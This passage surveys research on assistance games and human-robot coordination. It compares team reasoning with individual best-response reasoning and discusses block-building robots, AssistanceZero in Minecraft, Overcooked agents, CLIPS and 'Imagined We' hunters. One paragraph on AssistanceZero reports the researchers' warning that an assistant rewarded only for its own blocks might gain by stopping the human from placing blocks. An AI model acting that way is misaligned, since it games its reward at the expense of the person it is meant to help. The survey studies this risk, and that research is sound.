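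The robot's certainty also depends on the human being close to fully rational. With $b=0.2$ and the literal robot's rationality still at 1, a block at the side raises the pragmatic robot's belief in the wide shape to 0.95 if the human's $\beta$ is 10 and to 0.71 if it is 5. If it is 2, the belief rises only to 0.42, and the robot builds the tall shape. A person with a $\beta$ of 2 isn't especially erratic, since she would pick the better of two options 88 per cent of the time if they differed in value by 1. But the signal here depends on a difference of only 0.44, between 1.32 and 1.76.

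Lazarski and Fisac tested the method without human participants, by calculating the robot's beliefs in this one task for a range of priors and levels of rationality. The theorem is sound for the games it covers, but it is an open question how many real tasks are among them.

### Nested best responses or a common plan

Lazarski and Fisac use the vocabulary of teams, but their robot's procedure suits the individual reading because it never compares joint plans. This procedure is a form of level-k reasoning, which Bardsley and Ule treat as the individualist rival to team reasoning. In one version Bardsley and Ule describe, the lowest-level player chooses whatever stands out instead of at random, and the solitary human plays that role here. Lazarski and Fisac describe the resulting code, side for wide and top for tall, as a focal point that her behaviour makes salient.

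In the block game, a team reasoner would find the same code more directly, by comparing joint plans, without imagining a solitary human or a robot that makes mistakes. Only one plan earns 2 whichever shape the human wants. The wide shape needs both blocks at the side, so the robot has to answer a side block with another. The human must then start with the top if she wants the tall shape.

The nested procedure needs the literal robot to make mistakes. With $b=0.2$, a literal robot that never erred would build the tall shape whatever the human did, so the pedagogic human would have no reason to prefer either action, and the pragmatic robot would learn nothing from her choice. The solitary human and the literal robot are best responses to each other. Together they earn 1.6 on average, while the best plan would earn them 2. This is the Hi-Lo problem again, and strict best-response reasoning that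 starts at the worse equilibrium stays there. Lazarski and Fisac note that her preference might vanish if the literal robot were perfectly rational, which is why their algorithm keeps it noisy.

The nested procedure has an advantage over simple team reasoning when several codes tie for best. It starts from what the human would do alone, so it can adopt the code closest to that. This wouldn't help with the coloured buttons, because pressing one achieves nothing when she is alone.

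Stacy, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation*, propose a way to interpret signals that fits the team reading better. Each player imagines a single mind, a "We", that directs both of them, and treats a signal as information about what We want. In their simulated game, a sender knows which of several items is the target. She can walk to it or name its colour or shape. Both players get 8 points if either reaches the target, and both lose 1 for every step. If the sender says "red" and there is one red item near each player, the receiver should go to the one near it, because the sender would have walked to the other one herself.

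With six items, the simplest pair of "We" reasoners earned 78 per cent of the best possible reward in one layout and 64 per cent in another, while the most sophisticated pair of nested reasoners earned only 50 and 45 per cent. But the nested receiver ignored walking costs when it interpreted a signal. An individual who considered those costs could also work out that the sender would have fetched the nearer item. The comparison is therefore better evidence for considering who should do what than for imagining a "We". The same is true of Yun, Stacy and Gao's finding, in *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication*, that people's choices of ambiguous signals in a similar task supported reasoning about joint utility.

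### Interpretation and the power to correct

In the block game, the human is equally free to act with either robot, but if the robot is literal and starts at $b=0.2$, nothing she does affects the shape. Her power to redirect the robot therefore depends on how it interprets her actions, as well as on its willingness to help. The literal robot aims to give her the right shape and updates its beliefs correctly given its assumption about why she acts, but that assumption is false.

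Lazarski (2026), in *One Step to Alignment*, calls the pragmatic robot "corrigible by design". This is a narrower sense of "corrigible" than accepting shutdown. It means that whatever the robot's starting belief, the human can get the shape she wants with her next move. The game also leaves out some ways of objecting, such as putting a block on the far side of the room, although Lazarski and Fisac say that a robot that saw something so unlikely would typically lose confidence and stop.

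A robot that responds to deliberate signals can also respond to accidental ones. Someone who wants the tall shape and isn't thinking about the robot may start with the side, and the pragmatic robot will then build the wide one. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) analyses this kind of danger. Lazarski and Fisac answer that the robot's responsiveness gives the person more control over the outcome, even when the robot is wrong about whether she is teaching. She can use that control only if she knows how the robot will interpret her.

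## Uncertainty about the goal and uncertainty about the partner

In the block game, the pragmatic robot and the literal robot draw different conclusions from the same move because they make different assumptions about the human. The pragmatic robot assumes that she is doing her part in a plan to communicate, while the literal robot assumes that she acts as if she were alone.

A robot can be unsure what the human wants and whether she is playing her part. The standard assistance game gives the robot a probability distribution over $\theta$ but none over the kind of partner it has. Its optimal joint policy depends on the assumption that she will do her part.

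### Whether it matters whose goal is unknown

On the individual reading, $\theta$ is a fact about another agent. On the team reading, it is information that one member has about the team's own objective, much as a waiter knows what a table has ordered before the cook does. Either way, the robot updates its belief by the same rule:

$$b'(\theta)\ \propto\ \pi^H(a^H\mid s,b;\theta)\,b(\theta).$$

This formula does not depend on whose objective $\theta$ describes. The value of learning $\theta$ does not either, since it depends only on the robot's belief and the rewards.

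The readings can differ over $\pi^H$, the rule the robot thinks the human follows. A robot that reasons individually needs a forecast of her behaviour, while one that reasons as a team member uses her half of the best joint plan. If the forecast matches her half of the plan, the two robots will hold the same beliefs and act alike.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their model with an earlier one by Alan Fern and colleagues, which treats the human as part of the environment and her goal as a hidden part of its state. Their own model treats her as an actor in a problem that both players solve together, which they call crucial to modelling her incentive to teach. But that incentive belongs to the human, and a robot that correctly predicted her teaching could respond just as well while treating her as part of the environment. To distinguish a teammate from a maximizer of the human's reward,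 we need a robot that is unsure about its partner.

### Teams with unreliable members

Bacharach's theory allows for this. He supposed that each member, independently of the others, has probability $\omega$ of thinking of a situation as a problem "for us". Members who think of it this way reason as a team, and the rest reason as individuals. Gold cites a footnote in which Bacharach treats $\omega$ as the probability that someone identifies with the group multiplied by the probability that a person who does so goes on to team reason. He otherwise took the second probability to be 1.

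A protocol names an action for each member of a group to take if that member is team reasoning. A "circumspect" team reasoner ranks protocols by the expected value of the group's payoff $U$, allowing for what members will do if they don't team reason, and does her own part in the best one. She doesn't know who else is team reasoning, but she knows that anyone who is will have arrived at the same protocol. Gold and Sugden compare this to an underground organization with a cell structure, whose members know only a few of the others but know that all of them took the same oath.

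Gold and Sugden's Prisoner's Dilemma shows how $\omega$ affects the choice. The average payoff there is 8 if both players cooperate, 6 if both defect and 5 if only one cooperates, and members who lapse defect. The protocol "both cooperate" is therefore worth

$$8\omega^2+10\,\omega(1-\omega)+6(1-\omega)^2=6-2\omega+4\omega^2,$$

which is more than the 6 they would get by defecting only if $\omega$ is above ½. A circumspect team reasoner defects if she thinks her partner is too unlikely to join her.

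In the version of this model that Pacuit and Roy (2010), in *Logic, Interaction and Collective Agency*, set out, members can also receive signals, and a protocol says what to do after each one. In an assistance game, $\theta$ could be a signal that only the human receives, so the model has room for both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose that the robot is reliable, and that the human follows her half of the plan with probability $\omega$ and some other rule $\ell$ the rest of the time. The value of a plan is then

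$$J_\omega(\pi^H,\pi^R)=\omega\,J(\pi^H,\pi^R)+(1-\omega)\,J(\ell,\pi^R).$$

This formula applies Bacharach's idea to a case he did not discuss. A robot that team reasons chooses $\pi^H$ and $\pi^R$ together to maximize $J_\omega$, while a robot that reasons as an individual takes $\pi^H$ as given and chooses only $\pi^R$.

### Hi-Lo with a partner who may lapse

This difference changes what the robot does in the following Hi-Lo game. The two players choose at the same time, and each gets 4 if both choose high, 1 if both choose low, and 0 if they choose differently. The robot is reliable, and a human who lapses always chooses low.

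| Protocol | Expected payoff | Payoff when ω = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| Human high, robot high | $4\omega$ | 0.88 |
| Human high, robot low | $1-\omega$ | 0.78 |
| Human low, robot low | 1 | 1 |
| Human low, robot high | 0 | 0 |

A team-reasoning robot compares all four rows and chooses high only if $4\omega \geq 1$, that is, if $\omega$ is at least 0.25. An individually reasoning robot that expects a team-reasoning human to choose high compares only the first two rows. It chooses high if $4\omega \geq 1-\omega$, that is, if $\omega$ is at least 0.2. At $\omega=0.22$, the individual reasoner therefore chooses high, for an expected payoff of 0.88, and the team reasoner chooses low, for a payoff of 1.

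The individual reasoner hasn't made a mistake, given its forecast. If it alone switched to low, the expected payoff would fall to 0.78. It would choose low if it expected a team-reasoning human to choose low too, or if it assumed that she would match whatever it chose. But best-response reasoning alone doesn't give it a reason to expect either.

This fits Bacharach's result that individual "benefactors", who adopt the team's payoff but don't team reason, can have equilibria that are worse for the team. Pacuit and Roy locate such equilibria in a game about hard work, when the probability of team reasoning is at least 1/6 but below 1/3. But their printed payoffs, under which one person's hard work always helps the team, don't produce these equilibria. Gold and Sugden's Prisoner's Dilemma does, because mutual cooperation is an equilibrium among benefactors once $\omega$ reaches ¼ but is the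 team's best protocol only above ½.

The team reasoner has an advantage in the Hi-Lo game only if the human knows $\omega$, works out that the best protocol is low, and chooses low herself. If she chooses high, a robot that chooses low gets an expected payoff of 0.78, which is worse than the individual reasoner's 0.88.

Oddly, the protocol also requires her to choose low when she is team reasoning, even though she then knows that she hasn't lapsed and that she and the robot could get 4 by both choosing high. She should choose low because the robot has to act without knowing that she hasn't lapsed. Bacharach's method ranks protocols before anyone knows who will lapse, and Pacuit and Roy list what is rational afterwards as an open question.

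Bacharach thought that people who see a situation as a problem "for us" also get a sense of how likely others are to see it that way. A robot could instead estimate this probability, $\omega$, from experience. Noichl and Marx (2023), in *Simulation of Group Agency*, simulate 100 agents on a grid. Each team reasoner has its own estimate of the probability that its partner is also a team reasoner. Team reasoning stabilized under favourable conditions, such as a large share of coordination games, but it was sensitive to how many conventional reasoners the agents met and how capable those reasoners were. But the estimates in such a simulation are private, so two team reasoners can disagree about $\omega$ and choose different protocols.

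### Sugden's demand for assurance

Bacharach's team reasoner may do her part and find that nobody else has. Sugden thinks team reasoning should not expose people to this risk. On his account, a person acts on team reasoning only if she has reason to believe that the other members identify with the group, accept its objective and will reason in the same way. Gold and Sugden liken her commitment to a country's ratification of a treaty that comes into force only when enough countries have ratified it. She is bound as soon as she makes the commitment, but she doesn't have to act on it until the others have made it too.

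Assurance can come from public promises or from experience. If people in a town nearly always give directions to strangers, each has some reason to expect the practice to continue. A human and a robot that have worked together for months might have this kind of assurance, but a new user wouldn't.

Gold points out that under uncertainty, Sugden's version does not maximize expected utility. In the Hi-Lo game with $\omega=0.9$, the protocol "both high" is worth 3.6, and Bacharach's robot would follow it. Sugden's robot might not count 0.9 as assurance, and then it would not team reason. It could still choose high, but as an individual who predicts that the human probably will.

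The usual reason for demanding assurance that a partner will cooperate is weak in an assistance game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gains at the cooperator's expense. When the human and the robot share the same payoff, a human who fails to cooperate gains nothing by it, and the expected payoff already includes the loss from failing to coordinate.

Sugden's account fits a robot assistant badly in another way. His team reasoner accepts the group's objective but doesn't necessarily want to pursue it if the others fail to reciprocate. An assistance-game robot is meant to pursue the human's reward whether or not the human does her part. If the robot is a team member, it is closer to Bacharach's kind, who does the best she can for the group when others fall short.

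### Which mistake about the human is worse

If the human moves first in the Hi-Lo game, the robot can match her choice. At $\omega=0.22$ their expected payoff is then 1.66, higher than under any protocol for simultaneous moves. But the robot can't tell from her choice why she made it. Milli and Dragan ask whether it is worse for a robot to mistake a teacher for someone acting alone or to make the opposite mistake.

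Their proof takes three lines. Let $U(H,R)$ be the common payoff, and let $H_0$ be a literal human, who pursues her goal without trying to teach. The literal robot $R_0$ is the best response to her. The pedagogic human $H_1$ does at least as well with this robot as $H_0$ does, and the pragmatic robot $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$. Then

$$U(H_0,R_1)\ \le\ U(H_0,R_0)\ \le\ U(H_1,R_0)\ \le\ U(H_1,R_1).$$

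The first and last inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to its own human, and the middle one holds because $H_1$ improves on $H_0$. So in any common-payoff game, a literal robot with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a literal human. The human doesn't have to be rational, as long as she does at least as well with the literal robot by teaching as by acting literally.

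The block game illustrates the theorem. With a 20 per cent chance that she wants the wide shape, the average payoffs are:

| | Human who teaches | Human who acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 2 | 1.2 |
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The pragmatic robot loses with a literal human because when she wants the tall shape, half the time she starts with the side, and the robot then builds the wide one.

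With these payoffs, the literal robot has the better worst case, 1.6 against 1.2, and the theorem implies that its worst case with these two kinds of human is never lower than the pragmatic robot's. But the pragmatic robot has the higher average here if more than half of the people it meets are teaching. A robot that knew the proportion could include it in its update. After a block at the side, its belief in the wide shape would be $0.2/(0.2+0.4(1-\omega))$, where $\omega$ is now the probability that she is teaching. This belief exceeds ½ when $\omega$ does.

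The theorem also does not cover every robot that relies on its partner. It assumes that the human improves on what she did before, given the literal robot's behaviour. A team reasoner who goes straight to the best joint plan may not do that. Suppose both players get 10 if they both choose A, 9 if they both choose B, 8 if only the robot chooses A, and 0 if only the human does. She has always chosen B, so the literal robot's best response is B. If she starts team reasoning and switches to A while the robot still chooses B, they get 0, which is worse than the 8 they would get if only the robot team-reasoned and switched.

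### Robots that learn from real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan also tested the four pairings on data from the coloured-tile experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which sixty people steered through grids with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would see their route and that the learner's points would be added to their bonus. Milli and Dragan gave the recorded routes to a literal robot and a pragmatic one and counted how often each guessed the right reward function.

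As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one with people who were trying to teach, though this difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic robot did better than the literal one with simulated teachers, who behaved exactly as the model assumed.

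One explanation is that people who try to teach don't all do it in the way the model assumes. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70 per cent of the people who were asked to teach, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of those who weren't. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70 per cent taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent and the literal robot's hardly changed. This is only part of the explanation, because the pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal robot. Real people must also depart from the model in other ways, which affected the literal robot less.

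Giving the robot a better model of people doesn't necessarily help it infer the reward. Milli and Dragan tried a model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour. It predicted the teachers' actions far better than either model alone, but the robot's guesses about the reward didn't improve. They show how this can happen with a small example that has two equally likely goals and nine observed actions. One model makes the actions four times as likely as the other does, but it gives the nine true goals a lower joint probability, 0.125 against 0.148. It is better at predicting actions that already reveal the goal under either model, but it does worse on the ambiguous action.

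This is a problem for any robot that manages uncertainty about its partner by estimating a single $\omega$. Its model of what people do when they teach, or when they lapse, can be wrong even if the estimate is right for the population.

### The case for a responsive robot

Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives the human more control even when its model of her is wrong. This is compatible with the theorem because Milli and Dragan hold the human's behaviour fixed and ask how much reward it produces, whereas Lazarski and Fisac ask how much she could get if she behaved differently.

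Their reply is stronger when people have time to learn. Someone who wants the tall shape and keeps getting the wide one may learn to start on top. But if she wants the wide shape from the literal robot, she can't learn a way to get it while the robot's prior stays at 0.2, though at 1/3 or above the literal robot can build that shape too. Milli and Dragan's robots began with all eight reward functions equally likely, so their experiment didn't test the situation that worries Lazarski and Fisac most. But Lazarski and Fisac have no evidence that people would learn to use the control. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots that are easier to teach, which might mean simpler ones.

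### A prior that both players know

The best way to teach a robot depends on what it already believes. The 2016 definition therefore assumes that both players know the prior $P_0$. Lazarski and Fisac explain that either player can then calculate the robot's belief after any action, for a given human policy. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* treats the assistance game as a signalling game with the human as the sender, and also assumes common knowledge of the prior's parameters. In practice, engineers would choose or train the robot's prior, and most users would never see it.

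If the priors differ, the players can disagree about the best plan even though they agree on the value of every outcome. Suppose one plan for the kitchen earns 10 if the human wants soup and 4 if she wants a sandwich, while another earns 4 for soup and 10 for a sandwich. A robot that thinks soup is 70 per cent likely values the plans at 8.2 and 5.8. If she thinks soup is 30 per cent likely before she has decided what she wants, she values them at 5.8 and 8.2. *Hypothesis Testing under Subjective Priors and Costs as a Signaling Game* (2019) says that different priors turn a team problem into a game problem, even when the objectives are identical.

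This causes more trouble for the team reading, because simple team reasoning requires common knowledge that one combination of actions is best, and here each player would pick a different one. A robot that reasons individually can use its own prior and respond to whatever it expects the human to do, though it still has to predict her behaviour, which may depend on what she thinks the robot believes.

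The effect of a small disagreement depends on whether the sender commits to a signalling rule in advance. *Binary Signaling under Subjective Priors and Costs as a Game* (Sarıtaş, Gezici and Yüksel, 2018) studies a sender that signals to a receiver which of two hypotheses is true. When their priors and costs are identical, an equilibrium typically exists and the signal is always informative. This behaviour is robust to small differences in priors or costs only if the sender does not commit to its rule beforehand. That is a concern for joint planning, which also fixes the sender's rule in advance, although an assistance game is more complicated than this model because the human's signals are also useful work.

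Some codes don't depend on the robot's prior. In the block game, a fully rational pedagogic human uses the side for the wide shape and the top for the tall one, for any prior that rules out neither shape. She can therefore direct the pragmatic robot without knowing its prior. If she wrongly assumes that the literal robot's prior is ½, she might put her block at the side and be surprised when the robot builds the tall shape.

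Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use no prior. In their repeated game, the preferences $\theta$ follow an arbitrary sequence instead of being drawn at random, and the players have to learn to coordinate as they go. The benchmark is about 63 per cent ($1-1/e$) of what the best fixed joint policy would have earned in hindsight, because no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Over $T$ rounds, their algorithms fall short of this benchmark by an amount that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. If the players start with a shared map from sequences of human actions to robot policies, the shortfall grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall over 10,000 rounds is then 100 instead of 1,000.

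The method without the shared map divides the reasoning unequally. The human runs an algorithm that plans for both players, then plays her own half, changing plans rarely so that the assistant can keep up. The assistant doesn't need to know that there is a joint plan. It can use any of a broad class of standard learning algorithms that adapt to a changing environment to learn which responses to her actions earn the most reward. The human therefore reasons rather like a team member, and the robot like an individual. This demands a lot of the human, and a person is unlikely to carry out the planning algorithm that the guarantee requires.

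## What working assistants compute

Designers cannot make users run a planning algorithm, so most of the assistants discussed here start with a model of how people behave and compute only the assistant's actions. Others plan for the human and the assistant together, and some combine the two approaches.

### The user's behaviour as an input

The first approach is older than the 2016 paper on assistance games. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes a user with a hidden goal, such as a dish she wants to cook or a folder she wants to open. She and the assistant take turns, and the assistant sees her actions but not her goal. The problem definition includes her policy, which gives the probability of each of her actions for each state and goal. This policy need not be a good one. The assistant maximizes the expected total reward, measured from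 her point of view.

Once the human's policy is fixed, the assistant is the only decision-maker left, and the problem is an ordinary POMDP in which the hidden part of the state is her goal. Fern and colleagues prove that this problem is still PSPACE-complete even if every action has a predictable effect, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP. They therefore study an easier version, in which the assistant guesses each of her actions in advance and tries to help with it. A correct guess earns a bonus of 1, and a wrong guess does no harm.

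A simple assistant always guesses that the human will take her most likely next action. Fern and colleagues prove that this assistant's expected loss, relative to one that knows the goal, is at most the entropy of the goal distribution. The reason is easiest to see when each goal leads to predictable behaviour, because each wrong guess then rules out goals that held at least half of the probability. If the goal is one of 16 equally likely folders, the assistant can guess wrong at most four times.

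Rohin Shah and colleagues made the same reduction for assistance games in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). They showed that finding the best response to a fixed human policy $\hat\pi^H$ is equivalent to solving a single-agent POMDP. The assistant solves

$$\max_{\pi^R} J(\hat\pi^H,\pi^R)\quad\text{instead of}\quad \max_{\pi^H,\,\pi^R} J(\pi^H,\pi^R).$$

### Building houses with AssistanceZero

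*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied this reduction to a far larger problem, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. An assistant helps someone build a house in a version of Minecraft, a video game about placing and breaking blocks, and only the human can see the blueprint. The building site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types (counting air). Both players get 1 point whenever either places or breaks a block correctly, and both lose 1 whenever either makes a mistake.

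Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard algorithm that learns from reward by trial and error, but the assistant hardly helped. Early in training, most of the blocks it places are wrong, so it learns to leave the blocks alone. The shared reward is also a noisy signal, because it depends on what the human does. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly. But they warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the human from placing blocks and placing them itself.

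Their own algorithm adapts AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through a tree of possible moves. AlphaZero knows the rules of its game, but the assistant doesn't know which blocks are correct or what the human will do next. A neural network therefore learns to predict both from the history of play. It also learns which of the assistant's actions look promising and how much reward to expect. The assistant then searches as follows:

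1. It picks an action for itself that looks promising or that it has seldom tried.
2. It draws an action for the human from the network's predictions.
3. It works out the next state and estimates the reward by averaging over possible blueprints: $\hat R=\sum_\theta R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)\,\hat p(\theta\mid h')$, where $h'$ is the history including both new actions.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a position it hasn't examined, estimates the value of that position, and uses the result to update its estimates for the actions that led there.

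After many repetitions, the assistant favours the action it has explored most. Each branch of the tree is a pair of actions, one for each player, but the assistant chooses only its own action and predicts the human's. It therefore approximates a best response and does not solve for a joint policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on houses they had not seen in training, with a simulated human that imitated people:

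| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

How well a best response works depends on the model of the human it responds to, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. Two learned to build by maximizing reward. They finished almost the whole house within ten minutes, compared with 80 per cent for real people, and predicted people's actions badly. Three imitated recordings of five people, who built alone in half of the sessions and with an experienced player's help in the rest. These models predicted actions well, but their small errors added up, and they finished at most 41 per cent in ten minutes. The last three used piKL, which combines imitation with looking ahead for reward. The one the researchers chose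 finished 75 per cent and predicted people's actions nearly as well as the best imitator. Across the different simulated humans, the piKL models produced the best assistants and the reward-maximizing models the worst.

The formal model also makes teaching harder to represent, because it assumes for simplicity that the human's action depends only on the state of the building and her goal. In the best joint plan, her action can also depend on what the robot believes. The imitation models do take earlier moves into account, so they may learn some of the ways the recorded players adjusted to their assistant, but they can't generate a new way to teach a new assistant.

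Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two methods modelled on how language models are trained. One assistant learned to predict the human's actions from 10,000 simulated sessions without seeing the blueprint, and acted only when it was confident, like a code-completion tool. The other had further training to imitate an expert human assistant. These two assistants built 2.3 and 2.9 per cent of the house respectively when paired with the piKL human. AssistanceZero built 26 per cent and cut the human's building actions from 245 to 179. The researchers did not test full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which would have been hard to apply in this game.

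Sixteen people then each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the assistant that imitated an expert, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human, in varying order. On a five-point scale, they rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it broke others like them. The assistant produced this behaviour, which looks like that of an attentive teammate, by best-responding. The study had no assistant that planned for both players, so we can't tell from it whether such an assistant would have done better.

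Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way. One language model would play a person with a task, and another would judge whether the chatbot had completed it. The chatbot would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, because its reward would depend on the whole conversation. The chatbot would still learn a best response to a simulated person.

### When the partner doesn't follow the plan

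Another experiment did test a joint planner. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it in a dish, and both get 20 points. Both players know the goal, so the agent is uncertain only about its partner.

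Three kinds of agent chose actions suited to a partner like themselves. One was trained with copies of itself (self-play), and another with a population of similar agents. The third, a "coupled" planner, worked out the best joint plan for both cooks, took its own first step, and replanned after seeing what its partner did. It resembles Hakli's robot that simulates a group, except that it never revises its assumptions about its partner. Carroll and colleagues compared these agents with others that had a model trained to imitate recordings of people cooking together.

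The three kinds of agent did very well with partners of their own kind and much worse with a simulated human. In one example of how this can happen, the human is standing near a finished soup, and the best joint plan is for her to add an onion to the other pot while the agent serves the soup. But she seems to be going for a dish so that she can serve it herself. An agent that expects optimal play assumes she will turn round for the onion, so it keeps heading for a dish too. A partner's mistake lowers the payoff for both players because they share it, whereas in a competitive game an opponent's mistake can only help an agent that planned for the worst case.

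A planner with the exact model of the simulated human did better than the coupled planner. But a planner with a slightly different model, learned from other recordings, got stuck in loops and could do much worse. Best-responding is therefore not safe in itself, because it also depends on an assumption about the partner.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played with one kind of agent in five kitchens. The agent trained with a human model scored higher than the self-play and population agents in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the other two. The difference was smaller than in simulation, possibly because people adapted to the other agents. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play and population agents usually kept to one direction and repeatedly collided with people until the people gave way.

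This study did not include the coupled planner, so its evidence from real people is about self-play. Self-play is a weaker test of team reasoning because its conventions need not be the best joint plan. The simulations are clearer evidence against the coupled planner, but they don't count against every kind of team reasoner. Bacharach's circumspect team reasoner would have allowed for a partner who might not do her part.

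Later researchers trained agents with more varied partners. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), only the agent trained with a range of conventions beat the average score that people reached with an expert human partner in the ring-shaped kitchen. But training with partners who pursue the same goal in different ways doesn't prepare an agent for a partner with a different goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent trained with varied partners who all pursued the official reward. When its human partner collected only tomatoes, the agent ignored this and helped make worthless soups of mixed onions and tomatoes.

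### Inferring the human's plan for both

One way to repair the coupled planner is to infer which joint plan the human has in mind. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents a system, CLIPS, that does this. CLIPS assumes that the human plans for both players, carries out her own part and expects the assistant to do the rest. She may also state part of the plan.

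For each possible goal, CLIPS calculates how likely she would be to plan each pair of actions:

$$\pi(a^H,a^R\mid s)\ \propto\ \exp\big(-\beta\,\hat Q(s,a^H,a^R)\big),$$

where $\hat Q$ is the expected cost of reaching the goal after those actions and $\beta$ again measures how rational she is. It then asks how well each plan explains what she has done and said, using a language model to estimate how likely she would be to describe the plan in those words. Finally, it chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the plans she might have.

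Suppose a person asks for "the red key" when there are three. CLIPS can infer from her movements and the request which gem she is trying to reach, and fetch the key she needs to get there. If she asks it to unlock a red door and there are two, it can choose the one that leads to both of the gems she might want.

CLIPS models the human as a team reasoner, but its assistant is close to an individual maximizer that believes people reason as a team. The assistant treats her joint plan as a fact about her mind and chooses its own actions by their expected cost, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note is a different policy from the joint plan. They also have it update its beliefs only on her actions, not its own. Otherwise, it might take the fact that it had not yet acted as evidence that she wanted something she didn't need help with.

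In 30 puzzles with keys and gems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74. A version that ignored the human's movements gave it 0.55, and one that ignored the human's words gave it 0.31. People who watched the same scenes gave the true goal 0.67, and their judgments about how to help correlated at 0.96 with those of CLIPS. But these people were only observers, and CLIPS assisted a simulated human who generally followed a joint plan, as CLIPS assumes. The results therefore show that CLIPS interprets people much as other people do, but not how well it helps them. CLIPS also chooses each action as if it were about to learn the goal, so it assigns no value to acting to find out more about it.

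### Hunters who imagine a "We"

In the "Imagined We" models, the assumption that someone is planning for the group applies to every player, including the agent itself. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring an Imagined “We” in Human Collective Hunting*, tested such a model in a game where three hunters chase one, two or four stags around a screen. The stags are faster than the hunters, so the hunters need to go after the same one. All three get a point whenever one of them touches a stag, and they can't talk. Each hunter in the model repeats three steps:

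1. It holds a probability for each stag that "we" are chasing it, and draws one stag at random according to these probabilities.
2. It works out what all three hunters should do to catch that stag, and does its own part.
3. It observes what all three did, including itself, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

CLIPS avoids the third step. Suppose a hunter thinks each of two stags is equally likely to be the target. It draws the first at random and runs towards it. That action has probability 0.9 under the plan for the first stag and 0.1 under the plan for the second. Even if its partners' movements are uninformative, the hunter's own run raises its belief that the first stag is the target from 0.5 to 0.9.

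It makes some sense for a hunter to treat its own move as evidence of what "we" intend, because there is no fact about which stag the hunters are chasing until they settle on one. Treating the move as evidence commits the hunter to a target. In an assistance game, there is already a fact about what the human wants. If a kitchen robot guessed "sandwich", prepared more bread and then took the bread as evidence for a sandwich, it would become more confident without learning anything about the human. Inferring an intention that the players form together therefore requires a different method from inferring a goal that one of them already has. This contrast comes from comparing the two models and appears in neither paper.

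Tang and colleagues compared their model with a "reward sharing" model, in which three agents learned by trial and error from a common payoff. Each agent predicted what the others would do and evaluated its own actions accordingly, much as on the individual reading. The reward-sharing hunters earned less as the number of stags grew, even though they had trained separately for each number, while the Imagined We hunters earned about the same throughout. Eleven groups of three students earned more with four stags than with one or two, and with four they did better than the Imagined We model. Tang and colleagues suggest that two players sometimes dealt with one stag while the third went elsewhere, whereas the model always keeps all three hunters together.

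The comparison suggests that committing to one target works better than merely sharing a reward. It is weaker evidence that imagining a "We" helps, because the model also had a built-in rule that the group chases one stag at a time, while the reward-sharing agents had to discover this. An individual who inferred which stag the others were chasing and helped to catch it might do as well.

In another test, Tang and colleagues replaced one person in the recorded games with a model hunter. The Imagined We hunter matched the original team's choice of targets more closely than the reward-sharing hunter did, though the recorded people could not react to the model hunter. *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an “Imagined We”* reports that mixed teams of people and Imagined We hunters performed as well as all-human teams and gave a similar experience of teamwork. Replacing people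 with reward-sharing hunters worsened both the team's performance and the experience of teamwork.

In Stacy and colleagues' signalling game, the same approach did far better than the alternatives. With nine possible targets, the Imagined We pair earned 71.5 per cent of the best possible reward. A pair that interpreted signals only by who should fetch what earned 19.4 per cent, and one whose receiver considered only what the words could mean earned 3.7 per cent. These were simulations, and as with the hunters, the models being compared differ in several assumptions at once.

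### The same action from different calculations

With a single stag, the Imagined We and reward-sharing models are identical. Tang and colleagues used the same trained policy for both, so we can't tell from the hunters' movements or the calculation behind them which description is right.

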